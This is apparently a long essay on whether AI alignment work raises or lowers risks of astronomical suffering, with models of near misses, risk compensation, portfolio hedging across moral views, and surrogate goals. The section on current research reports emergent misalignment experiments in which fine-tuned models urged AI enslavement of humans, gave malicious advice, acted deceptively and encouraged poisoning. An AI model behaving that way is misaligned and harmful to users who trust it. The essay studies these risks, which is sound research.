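A funder also has to distinguish the effect of the whole field from the effect of adding one more researcher. Tomasik compares the risk of a near miss to the Laffer curve, in which tax revenue rises and then falls as the tax rate increases. The risk is almost zero with no alignment research, because nobody is aiming at human values, and zero with perfect research, because every attempt succeeds. It is highest somewhere in between, so whether more research increases it depends on which side of the peak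 we are on.

The field as a whole and further work in it can therefore have opposite effects. In the less favorable dartboard example, the field raised the chance of landing outside the bullseye from 0.24 to 0.36. Suppose that *h* won't rise much above 0.6 and further work mainly improves *b*. If more researchers raise *b* from 0.4 to 0.5, the chance falls to 0.30. Someone who wished the field had never started could therefore still have good reason to fund its next project. The reverse could also happen if the field has done good so far but its next project would mostly help others copy human values into an AI without checking for errors.

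The effect of adding one more alignment researcher depends on what that person works on. Someone who studies how to prevent sign errors probably lowers the risk of a near miss, while someone who improves an AI's general grasp of human values might raise it. Tomasik therefore thinks people worried about near misses can do more by promoting research on avoiding them than by trying to grow or shrink the alignment field. The curve also leaves out every other source of suffering, including the computations of an indifferent AI, so the field could make near misses more likely and still reduce s-risks overall.

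### Three futures

In *Outcome robustness and implementation robustness*, DiGiovanni splits the claim that an intervention does good into two parts. The first, outcome robustness, is that a change in the intended direction would be good. The second, implementation robustness, is that what we actually do would bring about that change without causing something worse.

DiGiovanni has a toy case in which the target is clearly good and the attempt may still do harm. There are three possible futures, with benevolent people in charge, with a rogue AI in charge, or with malevolent values in charge, and they rank in that order. An intervention moves 10% of probability from the rogue future to the benevolent one and 1% from the rogue future to the malevolent one. If *B*, *R* and *M* are the values of the benevolent, rogue and malevolent futures, the change in expected value is

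0.10 × (*B* − *R*) − 0.01 × (*R* − *M*).

Suppose the benevolent future is 5 units better than the rogue one. The first term is then 0.5, and the intervention does harm if the malevolent future is more than 50 units worse than the rogue one. If reasonable estimates of that gap range from 20 to 200, the change ranges from +0.3 to −1.5. So even if we know that the intervention is ten times more likely to help than to harm, we may not be able to tell whether it is worth doing.

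Moral views affect the answer by changing the value assigned to each future. This example uses the earlier scores of +10 for the greatest happiness and −10 for unbearable suffering, multiplies suffering by a weight *w*, and assumes that the three futures have equally large populations. Everyone is as happy as possible in the benevolent future and suffers unbearably in the malevolent one. If the rogue future contains neither happiness nor suffering, the intervention changes expected value by 1 − 0.1*w*, so it does good if *w* is below 10 and harm if *w* is above 10.

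But the rogue future might not be painless. If its inhabitants suffered moderately, at −2 each, the change would be 1 + 0.12*w*, which is positive at every weight. Once their average suffering is worse than about −0.9, the intervention does good however heavily we weight suffering. So a downside-focused person needs to know how much an indifferent AI would make its own programs suffer and how likely a malevolent future is, both of which are hard to estimate.

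The toy case assumes the 10% and the 1%, but nobody knows these figures for real alignment work. It also includes only three futures, but DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* that many relevant possibilities haven't occurred to anyone. Effects on animals make interventions against extinction even harder to judge, according to *Musings on non-consequentialist altruism under deep unawareness*.

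### When safety encourages danger

Alignment work might also backfire by leading the people who use it to take more risks, which economists call risk compensation. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had largely cancelled out the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. Similarly, reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains AI on people's ratings of its answers, makes models more reliable, and this may have made companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

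A simple model shows how strong the effect could be. After others have done an amount *S* of safety work, a company chooses *C*, the capability of the system it releases. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is e^(−*C*/*S*), so it falls with capability and rises with safety work. Catastrophe is worth 0 to the company, and avoiding it is worth *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the system. The company maximizes expected value by choosing *C* = *S* − *k*, or by releasing no system if *S* is below *k*. The table assumes that *k* is 1 and that capability beyond 9 adds no value.

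| Safety work (*S*) | Capability chosen (*C*) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% |
| 100 | 9 | 91% |

The first improvements in safety make a catastrophe more likely, because a company then releases an AI system it would otherwise have kept back. More safety work helps only when the company has no reason to go further. Aeroplanes probably followed this pattern. If they still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, and there would be fewer crashes than there are now.

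The model is extreme, because the company does no safety work of its own and reacts fully to everyone else's, so we can't use it to estimate how large the effect is for real AI companies. The effect on s-risks also depends on which kind of catastrophe becomes more likely, since a more capable AI that escapes control is better able to settle space.

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne defend a related argument, which they offer as a puzzle. Suppose a rock climber four feet off the ground asks you for chalk. You are certain she will eventually fall, and chalk will help her climb higher first. Refusing would be kinder, because she would break a few bones now rather than die later. Similarly, if an AI system is sure to fail at some point, safety measures that delay the failure allow it to become more powerful first.

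The argument has four premises: a serious AI failure will occur; the more powerful we expect AI to be when it first fails, the worse we should expect things to be; safety measures raise its expected power at that point; and we shouldn't do what we expect to make things worse. Cappelen and colleagues note that the damage may have no clear upper limit, because a powerful AI could torture people as well as kill them. The puzzle therefore applies to s-risks as well as extinction.

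Cappelen and colleagues discuss several replies. They answer optimists, who expect safety to improve faster than danger grows, by arguing that every safety measure depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect control becomes increasingly hard to achieve, while doing damage takes no precision. Others would limit the harm from a failure, or would look beyond the first failure to what people might learn from it and to the benefits of AI in the meantime.

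The effect of safety work on s-risks depends largely on whether it prevents failures or only postpones them. Suppose an AI would certainly fail at power 10 without safety work. With it, there is a 50% chance that the AI never fails and a 50% chance that it fails at power 15. If damage is proportional to power, safety work cuts expected damage from 10 to 7.5. If damage grows with the square of power, safety work raises expected damage from 100 to 112.5. So safety work that prevents half of all failures could do harm if the remaining ones are bad enough, but work that prevents nearly all of them would do good in both cases. The climber analogy assumes that a fall is certain, but nobody has shown that AI will certainly fail.

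### What s-risk researchers now think

In 2018, Gloor judged alignment work to be neutral to strongly positive for downside-focused views, depending on how carefully it is done, and had already considered most of the mechanisms for near misses. Gloor thought most flawed attempts at alignment would cause about as much suffering as a typical unaligned AI, but a few would cause much more. Many good ways to reach a utopia also help to avoid those worse outcomes, such as making AI corrigible (so that it lets people correct it), starting with a limited system that buys time, and not trying to specify human values completely in early designs.

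Gloor expected researchers to favor such methods anyway, because a cautious approach makes sense for an unfamiliar problem. His optimism assumed that researchers didn't feel strongly pressured by a belief that powerful AI was close. Under that pressure, the priorities of upside- and downside-focused people might diverge.

More recently, Jan Betley and colleagues, some of them at the Center on Long-Term Risk, gave language models further training on examples of insecure code. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, as the Center's *Research* page describes. They produced claims that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively, with misaligned answers in as many as 50% of cases for some models. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. It didn't appear when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security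 class, so the bad code alone can't explain it.

Even harmless-looking training can have this effect. In one experiment, researchers trained models on more than a thousand examples of cheating on small tasks such as writing poems. One of the models, GPT-4.1, then wrote fantasies about setting up a dictatorship and encouraged users to poison their husbands. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 15.9% of the time after training on unpopular tastes in things like music and architecture.

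The Center on Long-Term Risk's *A Case for Model Persona Research* explains such results in terms of personas, groups of traits that tend to occur together in the text that models learn from, so training that brings out one trait may bring out the others. The Center would rather have a misaligned AI that is indifferent to people than a malicious one, because a powerful AI with sadistic or spiteful traits could produce a future much worse than one with nothing of value. Its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* describes malicious personas as an alignment failure that is especially concerning for s-risks.

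These experiments give some support to both sides of the 2021 exchange. Language models learn human ideas from human text before anyone tries to align them, so their failures may well land on the dartboard, as Byrnes expected. But those ideas include cruelty, and small changes in training can bring it out. The evidence covers only what today's models write and doesn't show what a far more powerful AI would want. The Center warns that later systems may have personas unlike any human's, or that stronger training may determine their behavior regardless of persona.

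The Center also thinks attempts at alignment could go wrong. Its *Model Persona Research Agenda* suggests that telling a model to be strictly aligned, and then accidentally rewarding its mistakes, might make it more misaligned. Training could also make misalignment harder to detect. The Center reports in its *Summer Update 2025* (2025) that many intuitive approaches to reducing s-risks also backfire, and its researchers are developing tools to check whether their own projects would make things worse.

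## When a mix beats any single intervention

If alignment work might raise s-risks, a community could fund both alignment work and a project that lowers those risks. But one of the two presumably does more good with each extra dollar, so any money spent on the other looks like a waste. Anyone who proposes funding both has to explain where this reasoning goes wrong.

### The argument for a single project

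In *Giving your all*, Landsburg (1997) imagines a donor choosing between CARE, which helps hungry children, and the American Cancer Society. A donor who gives $100 to CARE has judged that CARE will do more good with it. If the same donor gives the next $100 to the cancer society, either that judgement was wrong or the first $100 changed the situation. It can't have changed it much, because hunger is too large a problem for one donor to reduce noticeably. An investor, by contrast, can meet much of their need for technology stocks by buying Microsoft shares, and it then makes sense to buy something else.

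The mathematics is short. A donor with a fixed budget *C* gives Δ*x* to one charity and Δ*y* to another. Let *p* and *q* be the good that one more dollar does at each. If the gifts are small compared with what the charities already have, *p* and *q* stay roughly constant, and the gifts do

*p*Δ*x* + *q*Δ*y*

units of good. If *p* is 3 and *q* is 2, every dollar that goes to the second charity instead of the first loses one unit, so the best plan gives all of *C* to the first. Uncertainty about what the charities will achieve doesn't change this, because *p* and *q* can be averages over everything that might happen.

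Landsburg has a test for people who still want to split their giving. Suppose you plan to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the cancer society tomorrow, and then hear that somebody else is giving $100 to CARE. If your own gift to CARE would be a good reason to switch to the cancer society, theirs should be just as good a reason, so you could skip CARE altogether. Landsburg bets that you wouldn't, and concludes that people split their giving because they enjoy having helped several causes.

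The argument assumes that returns are constant, that only the average result matters, and that one scale measures every kind of good. A longtermist funder could question any of these assumptions, and the kind of mix that results depends on which one they question.

### Diminishing returns

A large funder can run out of good opportunities. Suppose that *x* million dollars of alignment work does 3√*x* units of good and *y* million dollars of targeted s-risk measures does √*y* units. At equal funding, alignment work does three times as much good. But the best split of 100 million dollars is 90 million for alignment and 10 million for targeted measures, which does about 31.6 units of good, compared with 30 if everything goes to alignment.

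Someone with $1,000 to give shouldn't copy that split. If other people have already given $95 million to alignment and $5 million to targeted measures, the next dollar does about 45% more good in targeted measures, so the whole $1,000 should go there. A community can therefore end up with a mix even if no member splits a donation. Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, likewise finds that the most persuasive reasons for splitting apply to large grant-making institutions, not typical donors.

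Tomasik advises donors to diversify among small new charities, where returns fall quickly and funding several projects helps donors learn what works, but not among large charities that can easily grow. Research on s-risks is a small field, so the case for diversifying probably applies to it.

Diminishing returns can justify funding several good projects, but not funding a harmful project and then paying for another to repair the damage. Someone who measures everything on one scale and expects alignment work to do harm should stop funding it.

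### Aversion to risk

In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, Buchak (2023) defends splitting even when returns are constant. In her example, you have $200 for two charities, and each $100 will do either 1 or 2 units of good, depending on how effective the charity turns out to be. Suppose each charity has an independent, even chance of being the more effective kind. However you divide the money, it does 3 units of good on average. Giving it all to one charity does 2 or 4 units with equal probability, while splitting it evenly does 3 units half the time, and 2 or 4 a quarter of the time each.

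Buchak thinks it can be rational to give the better outcomes less weight than their probabilities suggest. For instance, someone might square the probability of each improvement over the worst outcome. Giving everything to one charity then scores 2 + 0.5² × 2 = 2.5. A split scores 2 + 0.75² × 1 + 0.25² × 1, or about 2.63, so this person would rather split.

That example assumes a world with no other risks, which makes it easy to confuse risk in how good the world is with risk in how much good the donor does. *On the desire to make a difference* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes the two using the story of Mustafa, who has $1,000 to give and thinks each of two health charities has a 50% chance of doing no good in the long run. Splitting the money might cut the chance that his gift achieves nothing to 25%, but this is a reason to split only if he is averse to risk in the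 difference he makes. If a donor is instead averse to risk in how good the world is, they have no similar reason to split and might put everything into preventing the worst futures.

Snowden rejects risk aversion altogether when other people's welfare is at stake. In an earlier paper, *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences a good reason…*, Snowden (2015) accepts that a cautious strategy may still keep a donor motivated to give. Bentham's Bulldog (2025), in *Diversify Your Moral Risk Portfolio*, splits donations for much the same reason, but believes that an ideal donor would not. The post compares such a donor to an investor who backs a hundred risky companies, hoping that a few will do extremely well.

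Vasco Grilo replied in the comments that an investor can lose only a limited amount, but a charitable project can do a great deal of harm. Backing more projects makes it more likely that some will do good, but also that some will do harm. Spreading money around is therefore a poor way to deal with alignment work that might backfire, unless the other projects do good in the cases where alignment work might do harm.

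### Hedging without a common scale

*Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* drops the assumption that one scale measures every kind of good. St Jules scores each intervention separately for each group it affects, using a range when no single estimate seems justified. Of the three interventions in the example, one improves health in poor countries. This helps people, but they may eat more meat as a result, and the effects on wild animals could go either way. The other two help farmed animals and wild animals.

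| Spending | Humans | Farmed animals | Wild animals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit on global health | 100 to 200 | −300 to 50 | −50 to 50 |
| 1 unit on farmed animals | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 | −100 to 100 |
| 1 unit on wild animals | −10 to 10 | −10 to 10 | 100 to 1,000 |
| 1, 4 and 5 units together | 10 to 290 | 50 to 4,100 | 50 to 5,450 |

Each number is an expected effect, and the columns can use different units. The worst case for farmed animals in the combined portfolio is −300 + 4 × 100 − 5 × 10 = 50, and the other columns work the same way. Each intervention alone, and each pair, might do harm in at least one column, but all three together do good in every column.

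St Jules expects such combinations to exist in practice because people pick interventions for how well they do on their main target. A good campaign for farmed animals helps them about as effectively as anyone can. The health programme was picked for its effect on health, and its harm to farmed animals is a side effect, so the campaign should be able to offset that harm at a reasonable cost.

A commenter on the post tried this with real charities. On pessimistic assumptions, saving a life gives someone 60 more years, with ten farmed animals alive at any time to feed them, which comes to 600 animal-years. According to a 2018 estimate, The Humane League's corporate campaigns moved hens from cages to aviaries for ten hen-years per dollar. The commenter guessed that this was a tenth as good as sparing a hen from farming, so each dollar would offset one animal-year. Offsetting the harm would then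 cost $600, about a fifth of the cost of saving a life through Malaria Consortium. If moving a hen to an aviary is only a hundredth as good as sparing her, the offset costs $6,000, twice as much as saving the life.

St Jules points out that the benefit in a hedge can come much earlier or later than the harm it makes up for, and that someone else might provide it. But some moral theories forbid certain acts whatever good accompanies them. If such a theory forbade alignment work, adding other projects to the portfolio wouldn't make that work acceptable.

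St Jules uses two rules to choose among portfolios. Under the maximality rule, we reject an option if another is better in expectation on some view we take seriously and no worse on any. This rule usually leaves many options open. In the example, it excludes doing nothing, because the combined portfolio is better in every column, but it doesn't exclude any of the three single interventions. St Jules thinks rationality requires people who judge acts by their consequences to follow this rule.

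St Jules also prefers robustly positive portfolios, where any exist. This rule excludes each of the three interventions on its own, because each might do harm in some column. St Jules endorses the rule only weakly, more as a personal preference than a requirement.

### Alignment work and a targeted measure

The same method works for two moral views. The table gives invented scores per unit of money, compared with doing nothing.

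| Intervention | Upside-focused view | Downside-focused view |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment work | +10 | −1 to +2 |
| Targeted measure | −1 to +1 | +4 |

Neither project is robustly positive by itself. If a share *t* of the budget goes to the targeted measure and the rest goes to alignment work, the worst cases are:

- **Upside-focused view:** 10(1 − *t*) − *t* = 10 − 11*t*
- **Downside-focused view:** −(1 − *t*) + 4*t* = 5*t* − 1

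The first is positive when *t* is below 10/11, and the second when *t* is above 1/5. So any share between 20% and about 91% for the targeted measure is good on both views, even in the worst case.

| Share for the targeted measure | Worst case, upside-focused | Worst case, downside-focused |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | −1 |
| 10% | 8.9 | −0.5 |
| 20% | 7.8 | 0 |
| 50% | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| 90% | 0.1 | 3.5 |
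| 100% | −1 | 4 |

More generally, let *a* be the least good that alignment work might do on the upside-focused view, and *c* the most harm it might do on the downside-focused view. Let *b* be the least good that the targeted measure might do on the downside-focused view, and *d* the most harm it might do on the upside-focused view. If the community spends *r* dollars on the targeted measure for every dollar of alignment work, the package is positive on both views when

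*a* − *rd* > 0 and *rb* − *c* > 0.

So *r* has to lie between *c*/*b* and *a*/*d*. There is room between these limits exactly when

*ab* > *cd*.

A package exists when the product of the two benefits is greater than the product of the two harms. Here the products are 40 and 1. The two sides don't need to agree on how their scores compare. If upside-focused people multiplied all their scores by 1,000, both *a* and *d* would grow by that factor, and the condition would still hold.

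The condition can hold even if the harm has been greatly underestimated. Alignment work could do almost 40 units of harm on the downside-focused view, rather than 1, and some package would still exist, though it might not be one that anybody wants. If the harm were 20 units, the community would have to spend more than five dollars on the targeted measure for every dollar of alignment work, up from a little over 25 cents. A small field might not be able to absorb that much money without *b* falling.

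There is less room for error in the estimates of benefits, because for each view the mix must include at least one project that clearly does good by that view's standards. If the targeted measure might do harm on the downside-focused view, neither project is sure to help on that view, and no mix of the two is robustly positive in this calculation.

The calculation also combines the worst cases of both projects, which may be too pessimistic. Suppose near misses are either common or rare. If they are common, alignment work scores −1 on the downside-focused view and a measure against near misses scores +5. If they are rare, both score +2. The measure needs only a little over a sixth of the budget to keep the mix's score positive in both cases, because it does the most good when alignment work does harm. Ignoring this connection and combining the two worst scores, −1 and +2, would raise the required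 share to more than a third. St Jules notes that any portfolio that passes the test when we ignore such connections also passes when we include them.

A mix can also beat a single project that both sides like, which looks like the intervention without trade-offs that Sotala and Gloor hoped for in 2017. Suppose such a project scores +3 on the upside-focused view and +1 on the downside-focused view. An even split between alignment work and the targeted measure scores at least 4.5 and 1.5, so both sides should prefer the split, although each dislikes part of it.

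### Macé's objection

In June 2025, Nicolas Macé commented on *Hedging against deep and moral uncertainty* that it matters a great deal whether we can add the separate scores. If we can, any robustly positive mix contains at least one intervention that is positive by itself, and we could fund that one alone.

The proof takes a few lines. Convert all the scores to one scale, and let *a*ᵢⱼ be the worst-case effect of intervention *i* on dimension *j*, where a dimension is a group of beings or a moral view. If the mix spends *w*ᵢ on each intervention and is robustly positive, then for every *j*

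Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*a*ᵢⱼ > 0.

Adding these sums over all the dimensions gives

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ(Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ) > 0.

The bracket is the worst-case total for intervention *i*. Spending can't be negative, so if every bracket were zero or less, the whole sum would be too. At least one bracket must therefore be positive.

In St Jules's example with equal weights, the worst-case totals are −250 for global health, −10 for farmed animals and +80 for wild animals. Macé asked how we could be confident that the wild-animal intervention does good overall and, if we were, why we wouldn't spend everything on it. With a fixed scale and constant returns, Landsburg's argument applies again.

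Let *k* be the number of upside-view units that one downside-view unit is worth. In the worst case, alignment work is worth 10 − *k*, which is positive if *k* is below 10, and the targeted measure is worth 4*k* − 1, which is positive if *k* is above 1/4. At least one of them is therefore positive whatever *k* is, as Macé's proof requires. Both are positive at *k* = 1, but alignment work is worth at least 9 and the targeted measure at most 5, so all the money should go to alignment.

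But neither project is sure to do good at every exchange rate. Alignment work might do harm overall if *k* is 10 or more, and so might the targeted measure if *k* is 1/4 or less. An even split is worth at least 4.5 + 1.5*k*, which is positive whatever *k* is. Someone who doesn't know the exchange rate, or doubts that there is one, can therefore be sure that the split does good overall, even if they can't tell which of the two projects does.

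With two views and two projects, the converse of Macé's result also holds, so a package exists if, for each exchange rate, at least one project is positive. Alignment work is positive up to *k* = *a*/*c*, and the targeted measure is positive from *k* = *d*/*b*. These ranges overlap exactly when *ab* is greater than *cd*, which is the condition for a package. So hedging can't produce good results from projects that are all harmful at the same exchange rate. For this reason, Macé worried that hedging doesn't help people who can't identify any intervention as better than nothing overall, and St Jules agreed that this was true of the original example.

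St Jules replied that some scores can't be added, because people are uncertain about values or because the values have no common measure. Gloor similarly argued that happiness and suffering have no natural unit for comparison. In April 2026, Grilo asked whether a person who accepted hedonistic utilitarianism and had precise probabilities could add the scores. St Jules thought not, because even pleasure and pain may have several reference points from which to build a scale.

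Averaging over possible exchange rates doesn't always help either. Suppose *k* is equally likely to be 1/10 or 10. Measured in upside-view units, *k* averages 5.05, and the worst-case values are 4.95 for alignment work and 19.2 for the targeted measure. Measured in downside-view units, the upside-view unit averages 5.05, and the worst-case values are 49.5 for alignment work and −1.05 for the targeted measure. Which project scores higher therefore depends on the arbitrary choice of unit. This is a version of the two envelopes problem, which St Jules gives as another reason a fixed scale may be hard to justify.

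Hedging can sometimes work even on a single scale. St Jules imagines two interventions that might each be worth anything from −1 to 2, but whose values always add up to 1. Either could do harm alone, but doing both is sure to do good. Macé's proof doesn't cover this case because it combines each intervention's worst result, and here those can't happen together. St Jules admits that perfect cancellation is unrealistic, but wonders whether real projects might offset each other well enough to guarantee a positive total.

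### Why compare with doing nothing?

The scores for alignment work and the targeted measure describe changes from doing nothing. This choice of benchmark doesn't affect maximality, which only compares options with each other. In the worked example, maximality excludes doing nothing but permits every division of the whole budget between the two projects, including 100% for alignment. Moving money from one project to the other always improves the result on one view and worsens it on the other, so no division beats another on both. Only robust positivity excludes giving the whole budget to one project, and it depends on the benchmark.

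If the community already spends 90% of its money on alignment work and 10% on the targeted measure, and uses this split as its benchmark, any change would make things worse on one of the two views, so no change would be robustly positive. The community would keep its current budget, even though that budget might do 0.5 units of harm on the downside-focused view compared with doing nothing.

St Jules (2024), in *Better difference-making views*, questions whether doing nothing deserves special treatment either. If only consequences matter, it shouldn't matter whether we call an option an action or an omission. Giving inaction a special role can also lead to paralysis. Suppose there is a 50% chance of a tornado if you do nothing. If you act, the chance is still 50%, but the tornado comes in exactly the cases where it otherwise wouldn't have. The world faces the same risk either way, but because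 acting might prevent a tornado or cause one, someone averse to risk in the difference they make would do nothing. Almost any action could have side effects like this.

Robust positivity is less likely to cause paralysis, because St Jules recommends it only when a robustly positive portfolio exists. When none exists, maximality still permits many kinds of action.

One alternative benchmark that St Jules considers is a random choice among all the options. If the options are doing nothing, spending everything on alignment and spending everything on the targeted measure, a mix beats this benchmark on both views when it gives the targeted measure between 40% and about 64% of the budget. But if we remove doing nothing from the options, the benchmark becomes an even split, and no mix beats it on both views. It seems odd that removing an option nobody wanted would have this effect. St Jules is willing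 to accept some results of this kind if there is an intuitive explanation, but finds the appeal of this benchmark limited.

Judging options by how much they improve on doing nothing may also be self-centred. Greaves and colleagues describe a person who prefers the option that is better in terms of the difference they personally make, even when another option is better for the world. If the person does nothing, the value of the world will be 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. One project raises these values to 20 and 10. The other leaves heads at 10 and raises tails to 30. Both projects give a 50% chance of 10, but the other possible value is 20 with the first project and 30 with the second, so a benevolent person should choose the second. However, the first project is certain to make a difference of 10, while the second makes a difference of either 0 or 30. Someone who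 values their own difference by its square root gives the first project an average score of 3.16 and the second 2.74, so they choose the first project even though it is worse for the world.

Hedging is closer to ambiguity aversion, a dislike of gambles with unknown probabilities, than to this kind of risk aversion. Greaves and colleagues show that people can be ambiguity averse about the difference they make without choosing the worse project in cases like the coin toss. But when several people act on this aversion, they can still leave the world worse off.

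In their example, one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Somebody will draw one ball from each urn. Bussaba wins if the ball from her chosen urn is black, and Rochana wins if the ball from hers is red. A win on the first urn saves 10 lives, and a win on the second does slightly more good. If both choose the second urn, exactly one of them is sure to win, which is slightly better than if both choose the first. But if each dislikes ambiguity about how many lives she herself saves, both choose the first.

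If one funder paid only for alignment work and another spent the same amount on a targeted measure against s-risks, their joint spending would be robustly positive, although neither funder's own spending would be. Requiring each funder to hedge separately could waste money if each knows its own field much better.

They could avoid this by counting the difference they make together. Greaves and colleagues accept that this works within a group, but wonder why the group should include only these two people rather than everyone. They suspect that anyone who pursues this question will end up caring simply about how good the world is. Gloor's proposal raises the same question, because it applies only to the longtermist community. If a government were already reducing s-risks, it wouldn't be obvious whether the community should count that towards its own package.

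However, the urn example assumes that Bussaba and Rochana agree about what is good. Upside- and downside-focused people don't, so they may have a better reason to compare a joint budget with doing nothing. Before contributing, each side can reasonably ask whether the group's work will make the world worse by that side's standards. A downside-focused donor can ask this without caring who gets the credit, and would have grounds to refuse if the answer might be yes. Someone who is unsure which view is right has no partner to satisfy, so this reason for comparing the budget with doing nothing doesn't apply to them.

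## Targeted measures against s-risks

A package needs at least one project that clearly reduces s-risks and does little harm on upside-focused views. Targeted measures are the main candidates because each acts on a particular pathway to extreme suffering and leaves good futures about as likely as before. Keeping humanity on Earth forever would block more pathways than any targeted measure, but it would also rule out an astronomical paradise, so upside-focused people would have good reason to oppose it.

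DiGiovanni says targeted and broad measures differ only in degree. A targeted measure changes only a few factors, which people can hope to understand, so it has fewer ways to backfire. But its value depends on a specific account of how things could go wrong, and if that account leaves out something important, people will overestimate the measure's benefits. Broad measures, such as making political institutions more stable, might help against dangers that nobody has thought of, but they have many more side effects.

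### Can anyone reduce s-risks?

In a 2023 appeal to alignment researchers, Gloor acknowledged that s-risk research is difficult. The field started with terrible outcomes and then looked for ways they might happen, whereas most charitable work starts with a visible problem and tries to fix it. People who search this way may exaggerate the dangers they find, and may find some they can do nothing about. They also have to predict how the world will work after powerful AI exists, which is far harder than anything skilled forecasters have shown they can do.

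Gloor proposes shaping the next powerful agents, which will probably be AI systems, instead of trying to predict distant events. Agents keep pursuing their goals as circumstances change. Someone who can't predict a chess master's next ten moves can still predict that the master will try to win. Influencing an AI's goals could therefore keep affecting its behavior in situations that nobody foresaw.

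Gloor would try to prevent powerful AIs from having malevolent motives or having little to lose. To a paperclip maximiser, an empty universe and a human utopia are about equally bad because neither contains paperclips. With so little to lose, it might bargain recklessly.

This approach assumes that people can influence an AI's lasting goals, and that they can tell which features of those goals make s-risks more likely. It doesn't assume that alignment succeeds. DiGiovanni suggests that avoiding the worst outcomes might take only rough steering of an AI's preferences, whereas making misalignment very unlikely might require fundamental changes in how people build AI.

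However, the worst s-risks also seem much less likely than extinction, so reducing them by the same proportion removes less probability. If AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction and a 0.1% chance of causing an s-risk, halving the s-risk would remove only as much probability as cutting the extinction risk by one part in 200. That could still be an excellent use of money for a downside-focused person, but for an upside-focused person it would be worthwhile only if it were cheap.

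### Keeping the worst goals out of reach

Hyperexistential separation, a direct response to near misses, means designing an AI's goals so that no small error could point it at the worst outcomes. DiGiovanni mentions a harmless case from 2019, when OpenAI researchers tried to train a language model to avoid text that people rated poorly, but a bug made it produce as much of that text as possible.

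One possible design adds a decoy to the AI's goals. Suppose the AI counts each unit of suffering as −1, and that a unit of resources could create 10 units of suffering. Its designers add a penalty of 1,000 for each unit of resources used to make a pointless object, such as a metal cube of an exact size. An AI that works properly never makes the cubes, so the penalty has almost no effect on what it does. If a bug reverses every sign, using a unit of resources to make cubes scores +1,000 and using it to create suffering scores +10, so the AI fills space with cubes instead.

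That would still be a catastrophe, but far from the worst one. The decoy also wouldn't help if the bug reversed only the part of the goals concerned with suffering, or if the AI had a subtly wrong idea of happiness.

A simpler option is to leave any detailed concern for suffering out of the AI, so there is nothing to reverse. But this gives up the benefits of an AI that cares about suffering. Permanently leaving out human values could also deprive upside-focused people of the utopia they hope for, whereas they should lose very little from a decoy.

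Hyperexistential separation exists only as an idea. Developers shape today's language models through training rather than by writing out a list of goals with scores, so there is no obvious place to put a decoy. Gloor thinks researchers would first need to understand how the relevant AI systems work internally.

### Conflict between AI systems

AIs with different goals might threaten or fight each other, causing enormous suffering that none of them wanted for its own sake. Fighting wastes resources, so they would usually do better to settle, but even rational parties can fail to reach a deal.

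DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* gives an example in which two AIs want the same resource. Each can bind its successor to demand 60% of it, and neither can immediately check what the other has done. Both might make the commitment and discover too late that their demands add up to 120%. Promising to back down if the demands clash might not help, because the other AI could exploit the promise by demanding more.

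The ability to make binding commitments can also prevent conflict. An AI could commit to cooperating only if the other AI has made the same commitment, which removes the risk of being the only one to cooperate. Research in this area therefore has to promote some kinds of commitment without making it easier to lock in hasty demands.

Ordinary training may not produce cooperative AIs. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025), researchers used standard reinforcement learning, which rewards successful behavior, on language models in situations where each agent can gain by acting selfishly but all do better if they cooperate. The models started out cooperative but became opportunistic, and could exploit even advanced commercial models. The researchers then adapted an algorithm called Advantage Alignment, which accounts for how other agents learn, to train models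 that cooperate and are hard to exploit.

These results come from simple social dilemmas, and much higher stakes could create different incentives. Upside-focused people should still welcome the research, because a war between AIs could also destroy the futures they value. The research could backfire if AIs that cooperate well with each other also cooperate against people.

AI companies could help reduce s-risks by coordinating with each other. DiGiovanni notes that AIs trained separately might have incompatible standards for bargaining. Companies racing to build the first powerful system also have little reason to take precautions against unlikely disasters.

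### Surrogate goals

A surrogate goal is an extra goal that makes threats less harmful when someone carries them out. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Bob, who lets an AI agent make business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on negative advertisements unless Bob leaves the local market. Bob could tell his agent to care as much about Alice burning $100 as about her spending it on the advertisements. Alice could then threaten to burn the money instead, and Bob would lose nothing if she burned it.

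Suppose, for illustration, that Bob would lose $600 by leaving the market, Alice would gain $500 if he left, and the advertisements would cost him $1,000. Suppose also that Bob's agent gives in to Alice's threat 40% of the time, and that she carries it out whenever the agent refuses.

| Alice's threat | Bob's average loss | Alice's average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Run advertisements | 0.4 × $600 + 0.6 × $1,000 = $840 | 0.4 × $500 − 0.6 × $100 = $140 |
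| Burn money | 0.4 × $600 = $240 | 0.4 × $500 − 0.6 × $100 = $140 |

Bob loses $600 less and Alice does no worse. To give her a reason to switch, the agent could treat the burning of $99 like $100 of advertising.

For this to work, the agent has to respond to both threats in almost the same way. If it gave in to the money-burning threat only 10% of the time, Alice would lose $40 on average by making it, so she would go back to advertisements. If it gave in 80% of the time, she would gain $380, which would encourage her to make more threats. Alice also has to believe that the agent has the surrogate goal.

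An adversary might try to coerce an AI that shares human values by threatening to create minds in agony. Giving the AI a surrogate goal would redirect the threat towards something harmless. Upside-focused people would give up little, because the AI would be no easier to exploit than before.

Oesterheld and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals in language models. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat, an equally expensive threat to burn money, and a pointless threat, such as spending $100 to bake pineapple pizzas. They asked each model to respond 20 times per scenario and measured how often it gave in.

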